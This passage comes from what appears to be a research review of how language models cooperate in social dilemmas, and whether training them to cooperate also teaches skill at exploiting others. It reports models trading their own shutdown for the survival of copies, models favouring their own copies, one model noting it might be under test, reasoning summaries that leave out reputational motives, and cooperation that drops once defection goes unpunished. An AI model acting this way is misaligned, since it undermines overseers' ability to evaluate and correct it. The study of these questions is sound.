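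Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and strategic depth scores from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but a ratio can be very large simply because the lower number is close to zero. Dividing the standard deviation across models by their average gives a fairer comparison. The result is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation, so the models still differed far more in how much they cooperated than in how well they played.

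These skill scores partly reflect disposition. Some of the strategic-depth games are centipede games, the take-or-pass kind that Saponara and colleagues used. A model scores well in them by taking at the point theory predicts, so one that passes out of generosity scores as a poor strategist. The cooperation scores also depend on the partner. Nine of the strongest models faced only programs with fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played one another, and some of those 16 almost always defected.

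Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 4.5% of their defections. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after 68.5% and 5.1%, and cooperated 39.8% of the time overall. But Opus's opponents cooperated in 72% of the moves it responded to, compared with 50% for Haiku. If Haiku had faced the same proportion of cooperative moves as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. The difference in opponents' moves therefore accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two models' cooperation rates after the first round, although Haiku's own defections caused some of that difference, since many opponents retaliate.

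### The last round

The final round of a repeated game is a useful test because nobody can punish a defection there, so a player who cooperates only to keep a partner cooperating has no reason to continue. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. The table gives Affonso's cooperation rates for five models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
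| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 behave almost the same in round 9 but completely differently in round 10, the last round, when Gemini's cooperation drops suddenly. The drop is strong evidence that Gemini's earlier cooperation was strategic, and it shows that Gemini understood the game. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its written reasoning still mentioned fairness in the last round.

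However, Affonso concedes that such models may not be inclined to use backward induction, which means reasoning back from the end of a game. A habit of copying the opponent would produce the same numbers. If 59% of Opus's opponents cooperated in round 9, its usual responses to cooperation and defection would by themselves predict a cooperation rate of about 57% in round 10, which matches its actual rate. An agent that copies its opponent without noticing that the game is about to end has neither worked out that defection would benefit it nor decided against defecting.

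To help separate these explanations, the evaluator could ask the model which move would earn it more points in round 10 and reward a correct answer. A model that answers correctly and then cooperates is knowingly giving up points, while one that answers wrongly may be cooperating by mistake.

### Drift between generations

Cooperation rates also changed sharply between versions of a model. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. If a company upgraded its purchasing agent to the next version, the agent might then deal with suppliers very differently.

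Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google, but the larger models do not follow those trends. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, close to the level of GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2%. These estimates are rough, since each larger model played every opponent only once per game, but they do establish that a developer's last model is a poor guide to how cooperative its next one will be. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the particular rankings are less useful than the size of the swings.

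The models differ widely in cooperation and little in skill, but this does not show that a developer can change one without changing the other, because models from different developers also differ in size, data and every stage of training. Suppose that training one model to cooperate made it much better at predicting others, while a rival company's model learned to predict equally well from practice at negotiation. Their skill scores would match, so comparing them would not reveal that the cooperation training had increased skill. Comparisons between successive generations from one developer have the same problem, because developers change many things at once between releases.

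The tests may also be too easy to reveal a gain. Every model was trained on a great deal of game theory before its developer shaped its behaviour, and could probably already play most of these classic games reasonably well. Coordination and strategic depth also do not cover the skills that matter most for misuse, such as finding a particular partner's weaknesses.

The closest the data come to a controlled comparison is a set of models that Affonso ran with and without extended reasoning before each move. Reasoning increased strategic depth in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cooperation barely changed, going from 39.8% to 39.3% for Haiku and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Flash. The case for working on dispositions requires the reverse, a change in disposition without a change in skill. To test that, researchers would have to compare two versions of one model that differ in a single respect,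 such as whether a steering vector is applied. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that shifts a trait such as altruism.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Even with two such versions, a researcher would have to decide how much of a change in behaviour to attribute to preferences and how much to mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. They assume that an agent assigns each outcome a utility, which apart from a constant scale is

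U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + n × environmental benefit

Here m is the weight on money, e the weight on inequality (negative if the agent likes inequality) and n the weight on the environment. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1. The altruism parameter a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. An agent with a = 0 cares only about its own money, and one with a = 0.5 cares equally about both players' money.

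The second half of the model describes how the agent falls short of maximising this utility. The agent may choose inconsistently, picking better actions more often but not always. It may give too little weight to later rounds, look only one step ahead, repeat its previous move out of habit, or sometimes pick at random. Each tendency has its own parameter, and a computer searches for the combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices most likely. If an agent contributes little to a common fund, for example, it may be selfish or may have failed to see that contributing would benefit it later. Games of different lengths help distinguish the two, because short-sightedness makes no difference when only one round is left.

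Abels and colleagues applied the model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three mid-sized language models they could run themselves. The models played three social dilemmas: paying into a common fund, contributing to avert a shared loss, and harvesting a resource that could collapse. Their partner was a program, and the prompt disclosed its rule so that the models did not have to guess what it would do. The models also took 15 questionnaire-like tests of how they would divide money or give to environmental causes, including the six-question test that produces the social value orientation angle.

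When the models had no instructions about what to value, the estimate of a for all three was about 0.5 from the questionnaires but close to 0 from the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma discussed earlier, a = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of w = 1 on the partner's points, which is enough to make an agent cooperate whatever its partner does. With a = 0, w is also 0 and the agent always defects. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have expected a reliable cooperator but deployed a nearly selfish one.

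Abels and colleagues found that all three models kept more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted even in the last round, where there is nothing left to plan, so bad planning does not explain the gap. They suggest the gap arises because the questionnaires pose isolated choices, whereas in a game several aims compete and the outcome depends on someone else. Psychologists trust these tests for humans because the scores have predicted human behaviour, but nobody had shown the same for language models. Models may also give generous answers when a question is transparently about generosity. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right, and some of the gap could come from the wording, since the study used only one wording for each game.

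Questionnaires did better when the prompt specified what the model should value. Across 23 such profiles, the correlation between the intended preferences and the estimated ones was 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.87 to 0.92 for the games. A model told to care only about its partner's money had an average a of 0.93 in the games, and one told to care only about its own had 0.05. Prompts can therefore set broad priorities, which fits what Saponara and colleagues found when they gave models one person's choices to imitate. The questionnaires were wrong about the disposition a model has without instructions, which is the one a developer would be trying to train.

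Preferences estimated in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the AI perfectly pursued its instructions. Estimating both preferences and errors also predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone. Both results suggest that the statistical model captures real features of these agents, but neither proves that it separates preferences from errors correctly.

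Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that any behaviour fits any goal, given a suitable planner, still applies. Abels and colleagues work around this by allowing only certain planners. For instance, their formula for inconsistent choice never lets an agent prefer actions it rates as worse, which rules out a planner that systematically works against its own goals. Their starting assumptions also favour agents that plan well. These restrictions are sensible, but they are assumptions, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not give a unique separation of goals from planning ability. They also warn that when partners don't disclose their rules, a model's mistaken expectations about them could be misread as preferences. Partners don't disclose their rules in most real interactions, and a lack of skill at modelling others would produce such mistaken expectations.

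### Different reasons for the same generosity

Willingness can also have different sources. An agent that gives up 10 credits so that another receives 40 may be altruistic, may expect the other to return the favour, or may share a goal with the other, so that it doesn't matter which of them has the money to pursue it. Perrault and Wilder point out that a single act of generosity fits all three, and they describe four kinds of experiment that can separate them:

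- **Change who will find out.** If the agent gives more when future partners can see its choices, at least some of its generosity depends on reputation.
- **Pay in something with little strategic use.** Credits can buy future favours, but a more enjoyable task cannot. An agent that takes on dull work so that another gets the tasks it likes is more probably an altruist.
- **Change how the partner is described, but not its strategic value.** If behaviour changes, the agent must care about the partner for some non-strategic reason. If it doesn't change, the experiment shows nothing.
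- **Change the partner's strategic value.** If behaviour stays the same, strategic reasons probably don't matter much. If it changes, the cause could be strategy, concern or both.

Perrault and Wilder used all four in the simulated economy described earlier, where a model that ran out of credits was shut down. In one test, they told OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 that the other model had the same weights and context as Sol. They called this copy its "continuation" in some prompts and a "fork" in others, and changed nothing else. Sol often accepted its own shutdown when this gave a "continuation" 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". The two partners were equally useful to Sol, so strategy can't explain the difference. Sol apparently cared enough about its copy to accept shutdown for it, but this concern depended on which word the prompt used.

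Sol was more calculating with more distant partners. Publicity made it more generous with credits and more willing to give up pleasant tasks, but no more willing to prevent the other model's shutdown. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, though it showed some concern for keeping every kind of partner running whether or not anyone would know. Claude Fable 5.1 was even-handed with credits largely regardless of publicity, and it also accepted its own shutdown to keep almost any partner running. The main exception was a partner that had spent its spare resources on video games. Fable was more willing to let that partner be shut down.

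Fable's indifference to publicity is good evidence that its generosity was sincere only if there is some independent sign that it can reason strategically, because an agent that didn't realise the benefits of a good reputation would be just as indifferent. One of the other conditions provides that sign. Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in a training evaluation with many repeated runs, and that each model's reward was its average number of credits. Sol and GLM responded by taking more for themselves. Fable began to favour its own copies over other models, which is a sophisticated response, since copies are likely to make the same choice and so can all do well together. Fable evidently could reason strategically, so its indifference to publicity is better evidence of good will than it would be from a weaker model.

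The same study gives a reason to be cautious about relying on models' written reasoning, as Yadav and colleagues did with o3. Most of GLM's change in behaviour under publicity came from responses whose reasoning mentioned reputation. Sol's full reasoning is not public, and the summaries often understated this motive or left it out. GLM also remarked in 19% of ordinary responses that the situation might be a test or simulation, compared with 4% for Fable. A model that suspects a test may be generous because it thinks the testers want generosity, and none of the four experiments is designed to detect this.

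### When incompetence looks like good will

A high cooperation rate can come from kindness, from good strategy, or from failing to notice an opportunity to cheat. Abels and colleagues also note that cooperation may reflect a wrong prediction of what the opponent will do. A player who flipped a coin for every move would cooperate about half the time, which is more often than 17 of Affonso's 25 models did, even though random choice involves no concern for the other player.

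Willingness and competence can be hard to tell apart, as with one of Affonso's models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. It cooperated after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and after 22.2% of their defections. Affonso finds no equilibrium strategy that fits this pattern and says it may be a by-product of training. But the half-caring agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above also does best by doing the opposite of its partner. LLaMA could be such an agent playing badly or a confused one with no such preference, and we can't tell which from its cooperation rates alone.

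The difference matters because later models will be more competent. If a model cooperates in the last round of a repeated game only because it hasn't worked out that defection is safe, a successor that does work this out will defect. A developer might mistake this for a loss of good will, although the earlier model had none either. People may also have already trusted the earlier model with decisions in which the opportunity to cheat was easier to notice.

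Training could make a selfish model cooperate by damaging its planning. Its cooperation rate would rise with no gain in strategic skill, so the method would look ideal, but the model would act selfishly again if its planning were repaired. Evaluations therefore have to check for losses of skill as well as gains, and a method should count as having changed only the disposition if the model predicts and plans as well as it did before.

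### Correlation with general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers a quick check for a related confusion, between safety and general capability. It combined each of many language models' scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, so a developer could improve on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, and might then present the gain in capability as progress in safety.

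A strong positive correlation between cooperation scores and general capability would suggest that a test of cooperation is largely a test of ability. A strong negative one might mean that weaker models cooperate because they don't see how to cheat, or that stronger models are less willing. Yadav and colleagues ran a version of this check, comparing each team's output in the normal game with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.16, and they conclude that capability does not predict cooperation.

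With only eight models, though, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Output in the normal game also depends on both competence and willingness, so a better comparison would use the version with requests automated. Across the eight models, scores in that version and in the version with replies automated have a correlation of about −0.17, which is again close to zero and too imprecise to mean much.

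Even with hundreds of models, a correlation near zero would not show that willingness and competence were unrelated. Some weak models might cooperate by accident and some strong ones because they understand what their partners need, and the two tendencies could cancel out. Strategic skill is also a greater concern here than general capability. A method that taught a model to spot gullible partners might leave its mathematics and programming scores unchanged, so it would pass a check based on those scores while adding a skill the developer meant to leave alone.

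## What else does a model learn when it is trained to cooperate?

To learn what cooperation training adds to a model, researchers have to test the model's skills before and after training, because comparing many models cannot show this. Several groups have trained agents on social dilemmas with prosocial or moral goals, but they mostly aimed to change behaviour and rarely tested for new skills. Much of the evidence about what else the agents learned therefore has to come from results the groups collected for other reasons.

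### Agents that start from nothing

The simplest case is an agent that knows nothing when training begins. McKee and colleagues trained their agents in self-play for 50 million steps on the coin-collecting game described earlier. In that game, a player who takes a coin of the partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. The selfish agents' combined score stayed around zero throughout. We would expect this if they ignored colour, because a coin of the collector's own colour adds 1 point to the total and a coin of the other colour takes 1 away.

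Two selfish agents could both have done better by leaving each other's coins alone. But a selfish agent has a reason to do this only if it expects its partner to notice when it takes a coin and to retaliate. The selfish agents never learned to cooperate in this way.

The prosocial agents had an easier problem because they only had to learn to tell the colours apart. If an agent puts a weight w on its partner's points, taking the wrong coin is worth 1 − 2w to it, which is a loss whenever w is above 1/2, whatever the partner does. The agents' preference replaced the strategic skill they would otherwise have needed, as the case for dispositions predicts.

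The prosocial agents learned to tell the coin colours apart, which the selfish agents did not, and this skill could be misused. An agent that has it can also take its partner's coins on purpose, as a punishment or a threat, so someone who wanted to build an extorter would do better to start from the prosocial network. This is a small perceptual skill, though, and McKee and colleagues did not test for anything more strategic, such as whether either kind of agent could predict its partner's next move. The prosocial agents also collected fewer coins overall, partly because they left some alone.

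### Moral rewards for a language model

A language model learns about cheating, bargaining and game theory from text before anyone trains it to cooperate, so the question is what the extra training adds. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b, a small model from Google, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the model chose between two moves with neutral labels and received a reward. They compared several reward formulas, in which ξ is a fixed penalty.

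| Goal | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own points |
| Utilitarian | Own points + partner's points |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Selfish and deontological | Own points, minus ξ for defecting against such a partner |

The utilitarian reward is the earlier weighted sum with w = 1, so a model that maximises it in each round always cooperates and does not need predictions.

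The deontological reward has a different advantage in that it depends on the partner's previous move, which the model can look up. In the combined version, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a penalty above 2 points makes cooperation the better move after a partner has cooperated, whatever the partner does next. After a partner has defected, there is no penalty, so defection is better in that round. The result is roughly tit-for-tat, which protects the agent against a partner who keeps defecting and requires it to remember the partner's last move but not to predict the next one. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion also makes cooperation conditional, but the agent has to guess the partner's next move.

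The purely deontological reward does less to determine which strategy the model learns. A model that always cooperates and one that copies its partner both avoid the penalty, so both get the maximum reward of zero. The first is easy to exploit and the second isn't, but the reward doesn't favor either.

Tennant and colleagues found that the moral rewards changed how the model played. They also trained a model on the selfish reward until it developed a selfish strategy, and the model unlearned that strategy after they switched to a moral reward. Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other simple games the model had not trained on.

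These results concern the model's choices, and the study reports no tests of general ability before and after training. Its tests that swapped the labels of the moves or reordered the payoffs suggest that the models had partly learned surface features of the task, such as which label to print. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) also argues that the training was so long, and the test games so similar to the training game, that it is hard to establish that the model generalised at all.

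A model that has only learned to print a particular label has learned nothing that someone who stole it could use. It has not gained much of a disposition either, because it may behave quite differently once the labels change. Developers want good conduct to carry over to new situations, but whatever makes it carry over might also teach the model something general about other agents. An experiment that finds little spillover into strategic skill is therefore informative only if the cooperative disposition has transferred to new situations.

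It is similarly unclear whether a model that unlearns defection has lost the selfish strategy or only stopped using it. To find out, researchers could reverse the training order, using the moral reward first and the selfish one second. If the model then learned to exploit its partners faster than a copy without moral training did, the moral training must have taught it something useful for exploitation.

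### Four hundred worked examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained models on examples instead of with rewards. They first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first and 98% of the time after its partner had cooperated. These rates hardly changed across six sets of payoffs. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, first movers cooperated 18% to 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs.

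The wording of the instructions affected GPT-4o more than money did. It cooperated after only 2% of its partner's defections when given the researchers' adapted instructions, but after 95% when given the instructions that the human players had received.

Lu and colleagues then made two versions of the model by fine-tuning. Both follow the formula

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given the partner's likely behaviour + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy

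where κ is the weight on a Kantian question: what if everyone acted as I do? The self-interested version has κ = 0 and the moral version has κ = 0.5. The moral version is not an altruist, since its formula never mentions the partner's payoff.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method as before shows that if the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is better when κ is above (1 + q) / (3 + q). This threshold rises from 1/3 when the partner is sure to defect to 1/2 when the partner is sure to cooperate. An agent with κ = 0.5 therefore never does better by defecting, so it doesn't need to predict what its partner will do. As with altruism, agents with κ between 1/3 and 1/2 do best by doing the opposite of their partners.

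Each version trained on 400 examples of the sequential game, each with different payoffs. In 320 of them, the researchers had checked that the right answer differed from what an altruist or an inequity-averse player would choose. Each example contained instructions, a description of the game and a worked answer that calculated the best move step by step.

Those worked answers matter for spillover because they gave the moral agent as much practice in strategic reasoning as the selfish one. Both versions are instructed to predict the other player's behaviour "by modeling their incentives and beliefs based on payoffs", and both sets of answers then estimate how often the partner will cooperate and calculate the expected payoffs. The moral answers include the selfish calculation and add a second term, even though a moral agent with κ = 0.5 could play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma without predicting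 what its partner will do.

However, all 800 examples assume that the partner cooperates 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. Because these rates never change, a model can learn from the examples how to use a forecast of the partner's behavior, but not how to make one.

| | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
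| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| Cooperates after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 92% | 56% | 49% | 91% |
| Average error in predicting people | 25 points | 27 points | 40 points | 4 points |

The last row is our own calculation. Lu and colleagues asked the models to guess how often other participants would make each choice, and told them that accurate guesses would earn points. Nobody used these guesses to measure skill, but we can compare them with what the human participants did. The row averages the errors in five guesses from two games. We left out a third game because its printed instructions contradict themselves about when the second player chooses. Including that game gives errors of 24, 22 and 40 points for the three models.

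On this measure, moral training made GPT-4o much worse at modelling people. The moral version predicted that others would cooperate 85% of the time when moving first, but the true figure was 30%. It seems to have modelled other players on itself, perhaps because its training included 400 exercises in imagining that others were like it.

This is some evidence against spillover. But if the moral version cooperates partly because it predicts that others will, its good behaviour depends on a wrong prediction, and a later model that predicts better might behave worse. The comparison is also rough, because the people were participants in one laboratory experiment and the models' predictions may have been about a different sort of opponent.

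### Is sensitivity to incentives a skill?

Lu and colleagues present greater sensitivity to payoffs and more coherent behaviour as benefits of their method. An agent that responds to incentives more accurately is also a better tool for anyone who wants to exploit others, so the greater sensitivity might be a case of spillover. That depends on whether the original GPT-4o couldn't work out which move had the highest payoff, or could but gave payoffs little weight when choosing.

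One result suggests that the training added something that prompting alone could not. When the researchers told the original GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still cooperated with every partner that had cooperated first, although defecting always had a higher payoff. After fine-tuning, the self-interested version never made this mistake.

But the models had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left them no room to think. Two small OpenAI models that reason before they answer, o3-mini and o4-mini, cooperated about 1% of the time in the same game without any fine-tuning. The calculation is easy for a model that has room to do it, and newer models generally have that room, so this kind of training would probably add less to them.

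The self-interested version's other choices suggest that it had not learned to calculate the better move reliably anyway. It cooperated every time it moved first, in all six sets of payoffs, although cooperating was the better move in only one according to the formula in its training examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct. The model appears to have learned a habit of cooperating first, much as Tennant and colleagues' models partly learned a label.

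It did worse still in the ultimatum game. One player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get 10 points. The unequal offers gave the second player between 15 and 40 points, so a self-interested player should accept all of them. The original GPT-4o accepted 92%, but training it to maximise its own payoff in another game cut this to 56%, and the self-interested version refused every offer of 15 points. The moral version accepted 49%, although its formula never favours refusal either.

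This makes it hard to call the result a general gain in strategic skill. The self-interested version learned one exploitative behaviour, taking advantage of a partner who has already cooperated. The moral version mostly did not, returning cooperation 89% of the time. Lu and colleagues did not give the moral version a selfish goal, so we don't know whether it would have exploited its partners more effectively than the original GPT-4o if told to.

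### Prices and side effects

A further experiment put the models in a market, where cooperation between firms means colluding against their customers. Two models each ran a firm, set a price every round for 300 rounds and saw the results. Each unit cost 1 to make. The firms charge 1.47 if each maximises its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they act together as a monopoly, which raises their combined profit from 44.6 to 67.5.

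| Emphasis of the instructions | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Exploring and undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The figures are average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs, with each model playing a copy of itself. The moral version charged the least under both sets of instructions. Lu and colleagues consider its lowest prices consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt.

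The formula in the moral version's training implies higher prices. A firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price would choose the monopoly price, because the formula counts the firm's own profit and leaves out its customers. For two firms with κ = 0.5, the stable price in a single round is about 1.71, well above the selfish level of 1.47. A model that had acquired this preference should therefore have colluded more than the self-interested version. The moral version's low prices must have come from something else, possibly an association between the word "moral" in its training and fair dealing in general. The low prices are welcome, but nobody designed the training to produce them, and the result rests on only three runs.

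When the moral version faced the self-interested one under the instructions to protect profit, it tended to settle on a price and stay there, which made it predictable. Lu and colleagues report that this rigidity let the self-interested version sustain a high price and earn more.

Lu and colleagues also tested the model on non-strategic tasks before and after fine-tuning, which is unusual in this literature. Accuracy on short factual questions barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. The share of harmless requests that the model answered properly rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Its score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce forbidden content, rose from 0.22 to 0.84.

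The jailbreak result is a very large side effect for training on 400 examples about a two-player game, and the paper does not explain it. The paper also reports these scores for "the fine-tuned model" without specifying which of the two versions was tested. This good side effect is evidence that this sort of training changes much more than a single weight in a utility function. None of these tests measures planning, negotiation or the ability to predict a particular opponent.

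### Which game the model practises

The choice of training game may matter as much as the choice of reward. *Pedagogical Games*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes models fine-tuned with moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language. Harmful actions then fell by up to 35% in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to the games. This is much better evidence of a transferable disposition than good play in another small matrix game. It also partly answers An and Du's complaint that earlier work had stayed within game theory.

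The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not after games of reciprocity between pairs of players. In a typical public goods game, each of four players has 10 points and can contribute some to a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But the group gets 2 points for each point contributed, so everyone does better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

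One possible reason for the difference is that a model can do well in pairwise games by copying its partner's last move, a habit that is of little use when there is no partner to copy. In a public goods game, the model cannot use its contribution to reward or punish one particular player, so it has more reason to consider the effect on the whole group. This is our conjecture, but if it is right, it favours shaping dispositions. A model that values everyone's points equally should always contribute in the game above, whatever it expects from the others, so the game that taught transferable good conduct would also require little modelling of others.

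The transfer also required the game's complexity to match the model's capability, so a developer cannot simply reuse one recipe. A fall in harmful actions is a change in conduct that could occur in a model that has become both more considerate and a better strategist, or in one that has become more passive and does less of everything.

Practice at games also does not reliably build strategic skill. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put language models through a curriculum of progressively more complex games, and the models' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%.

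### Swapping the goal

None of these studies directly measures how much exploitable skill a prosocial model has gained, because none gives the model a selfish goal and checks how well it does. We suggest the test below to fill that gap. It changes a prosocial model's goal, as a thief would, and checks whether the model is then better at exploiting others than the model the developer started with.

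The test begins with many copies of one model, divided into three groups:

- **Prosocial group:** these copies train on social dilemmas with a reward that gives weight to other players' points.
- **Matched group:** these copies train on non-social problems with the same layout, the same arithmetic and the same amount of feedback. For example, the model might choose between two lotteries whose results depend on the weather instead of on a partner.
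- **Skilled group:** these copies train directly in negotiation and in predicting opponents.

We need the matched group because any practice at calculating payoffs may improve later play. Lu and colleagues' worked answers include many expected-value calculations, so if we compared their moral version only with the original GPT-4o, we might mistake better arithmetic for a better understanding of other agents.

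Next, the researchers give every copy the same selfish goal of earning as many points as possible for itself. The easiest way is to put an instruction in the prompt, which simulates a thief who can only send the model messages. But a prosocial model may ignore the instruction and stay kind, which would make it look less skilled than it is. A more demanding method is to briefly train all groups further on the same selfish reward. This training also teaches some skill, so the researchers should measure earnings at several points during it. If prosocial training has left useful skill behind, the prosocial group should improve faster.

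Even then, a copy may keep its old goal. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a principled understanding of how agents trained on a sequence of tasks will behave in new environments. The researchers therefore need to check that each copy has adopted the new goal, which they could do by asking it to divide points between itself and a stranger who cannot respond. A copy that still gives points away has not become selfish, so its earnings are weak evidence of its skill.

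The selfish copies then play against fixed programs, so that any difference in scores comes from the copies and not from opponents adapting to them. The programs should have weaknesses that a skilled player can find. For example, the well-known program tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with it scores 30 points over ten rounds, and one who always defects scores 18. A player who notices the pattern and alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 40. This program probably appears in language models' training data, so most of the opponents should follow unfamiliar rules that the copies can learn only by observing the opponents' moves.

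Spillover can then be stated as the share of the available improvement that prosocial training provides:

spillover = (prosocial earnings − matched earnings) / (best possible earnings − matched earnings)

Suppose the best possible average is 40 points, the matched group earns 30 and the prosocial group earns 31. Spillover is then 10%. If the skilled group, which was trained directly in strategy, earns 38, the same formula gives 80%. These numbers would support the weak form of the claim, that work on dispositions adds less exploitable skill than work on skills does. They would support the strong form only if 10% counts as "almost no" skill, which the researchers should decide before they see the results.

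The skilled group also tests whether the games can detect a gain in skill. If its copies earn no more than the matched group, the games are too easy or too hard to detect one, and a spillover of zero would not show that prosocial training leaves skill unchanged. A negative spillover in the prosocial group would mean that the training had damaged the model's ability to plan or predict, as may have happened to the moral version's guesses about people.

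The main obstacle is the cost of training enough models. Two training runs with the same data can produce noticeably different models, so each group needs many runs. If earnings vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers need about 64 runs per group to have a good chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That is feasible for a model the size of Gemma2-2b but expensive for a large one, and the amount of spillover may well depend on model size.

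A first attempt would take much less work with Lu and colleagues' moral version. Its training instructions state the moral weight κ as a number, so an evaluator could set κ to 0 in the prompt, leave the rest of the instructions unchanged, and see how well the model plays for its own payoff. The original GPT-4o, given the same instructions, would be the comparison.

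## Can dispositions be shifted without training on strategic games?

Developers can shift a model's dispositions without training it on games by altering its internal activity while it runs (steering), describing a preference in the prompt, or training it on documents about how people or AI systems behave. Avoiding games gives the model less opportunity to become better at exploiting other players. Steering and prompting don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a thief who removes the steering or the prompt gets the original model back. Training on documents changes the weights, so it could add strategic skill.

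### Steering a model towards altruism

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. If altruistic and selfish answers produce consistently different activations, the difference gives a direction in which to push the model. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built steering vectors of this kind for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers from the Chinese company Alibaba:

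1. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping co-workers.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma ten times, following five different instructions to put others first and five to put itself first.
3. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
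4. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each answer, then subtracted the average for selfish answers from the average for altruistic ones.
5. While Qwen played a game, they multiplied this difference by a strength β and added it to the activations at layer 20.

In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a player who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and $55 when steered at β = 3. Steering also made it cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and pay more compensation to a player whose earlier loss it had caused. Its explanations used the word "kind" about once per answer at β = 3 and almost never without steering.

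The vector does not work like the weight w on a partner's payoff. Giving away a dollar changes the weighted sum of payoffs by w − 1, so an agent should give nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1. An agent that dislikes inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt model it would never give more than $50. Qwen's average of $55 fits neither formula, unless its answers were a mixture of extremes. The steered model may have been imitating a generous person.

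Subtracting the vector did not reliably make Qwen more selfish. Its choices became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but stronger negative steering increased its offers in two of the games. This may be because Qwen was already about as selfish by default as when told to be selfish, or because selfishness has its own direction that is not simply the opposite of altruism.

Steering Qwen beyond a strength of about 3 in either direction also made it less coherent. Its choices often stopped matching its stated reasons, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

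### More forgiving in words than in acts

Sun and Zhang used the same method to build a vector for forgiveness, but it had opposite effects on what Qwen wrote and what it chose. In one test, Qwen could send up to $100 to a partner who had returned nothing in an earlier exchange. The partner would receive three times the amount and could send some back. As steering increased, the grader rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving, but Qwen sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30. Its choices also became less forgiving when it could pay to punish someone who had cheated.

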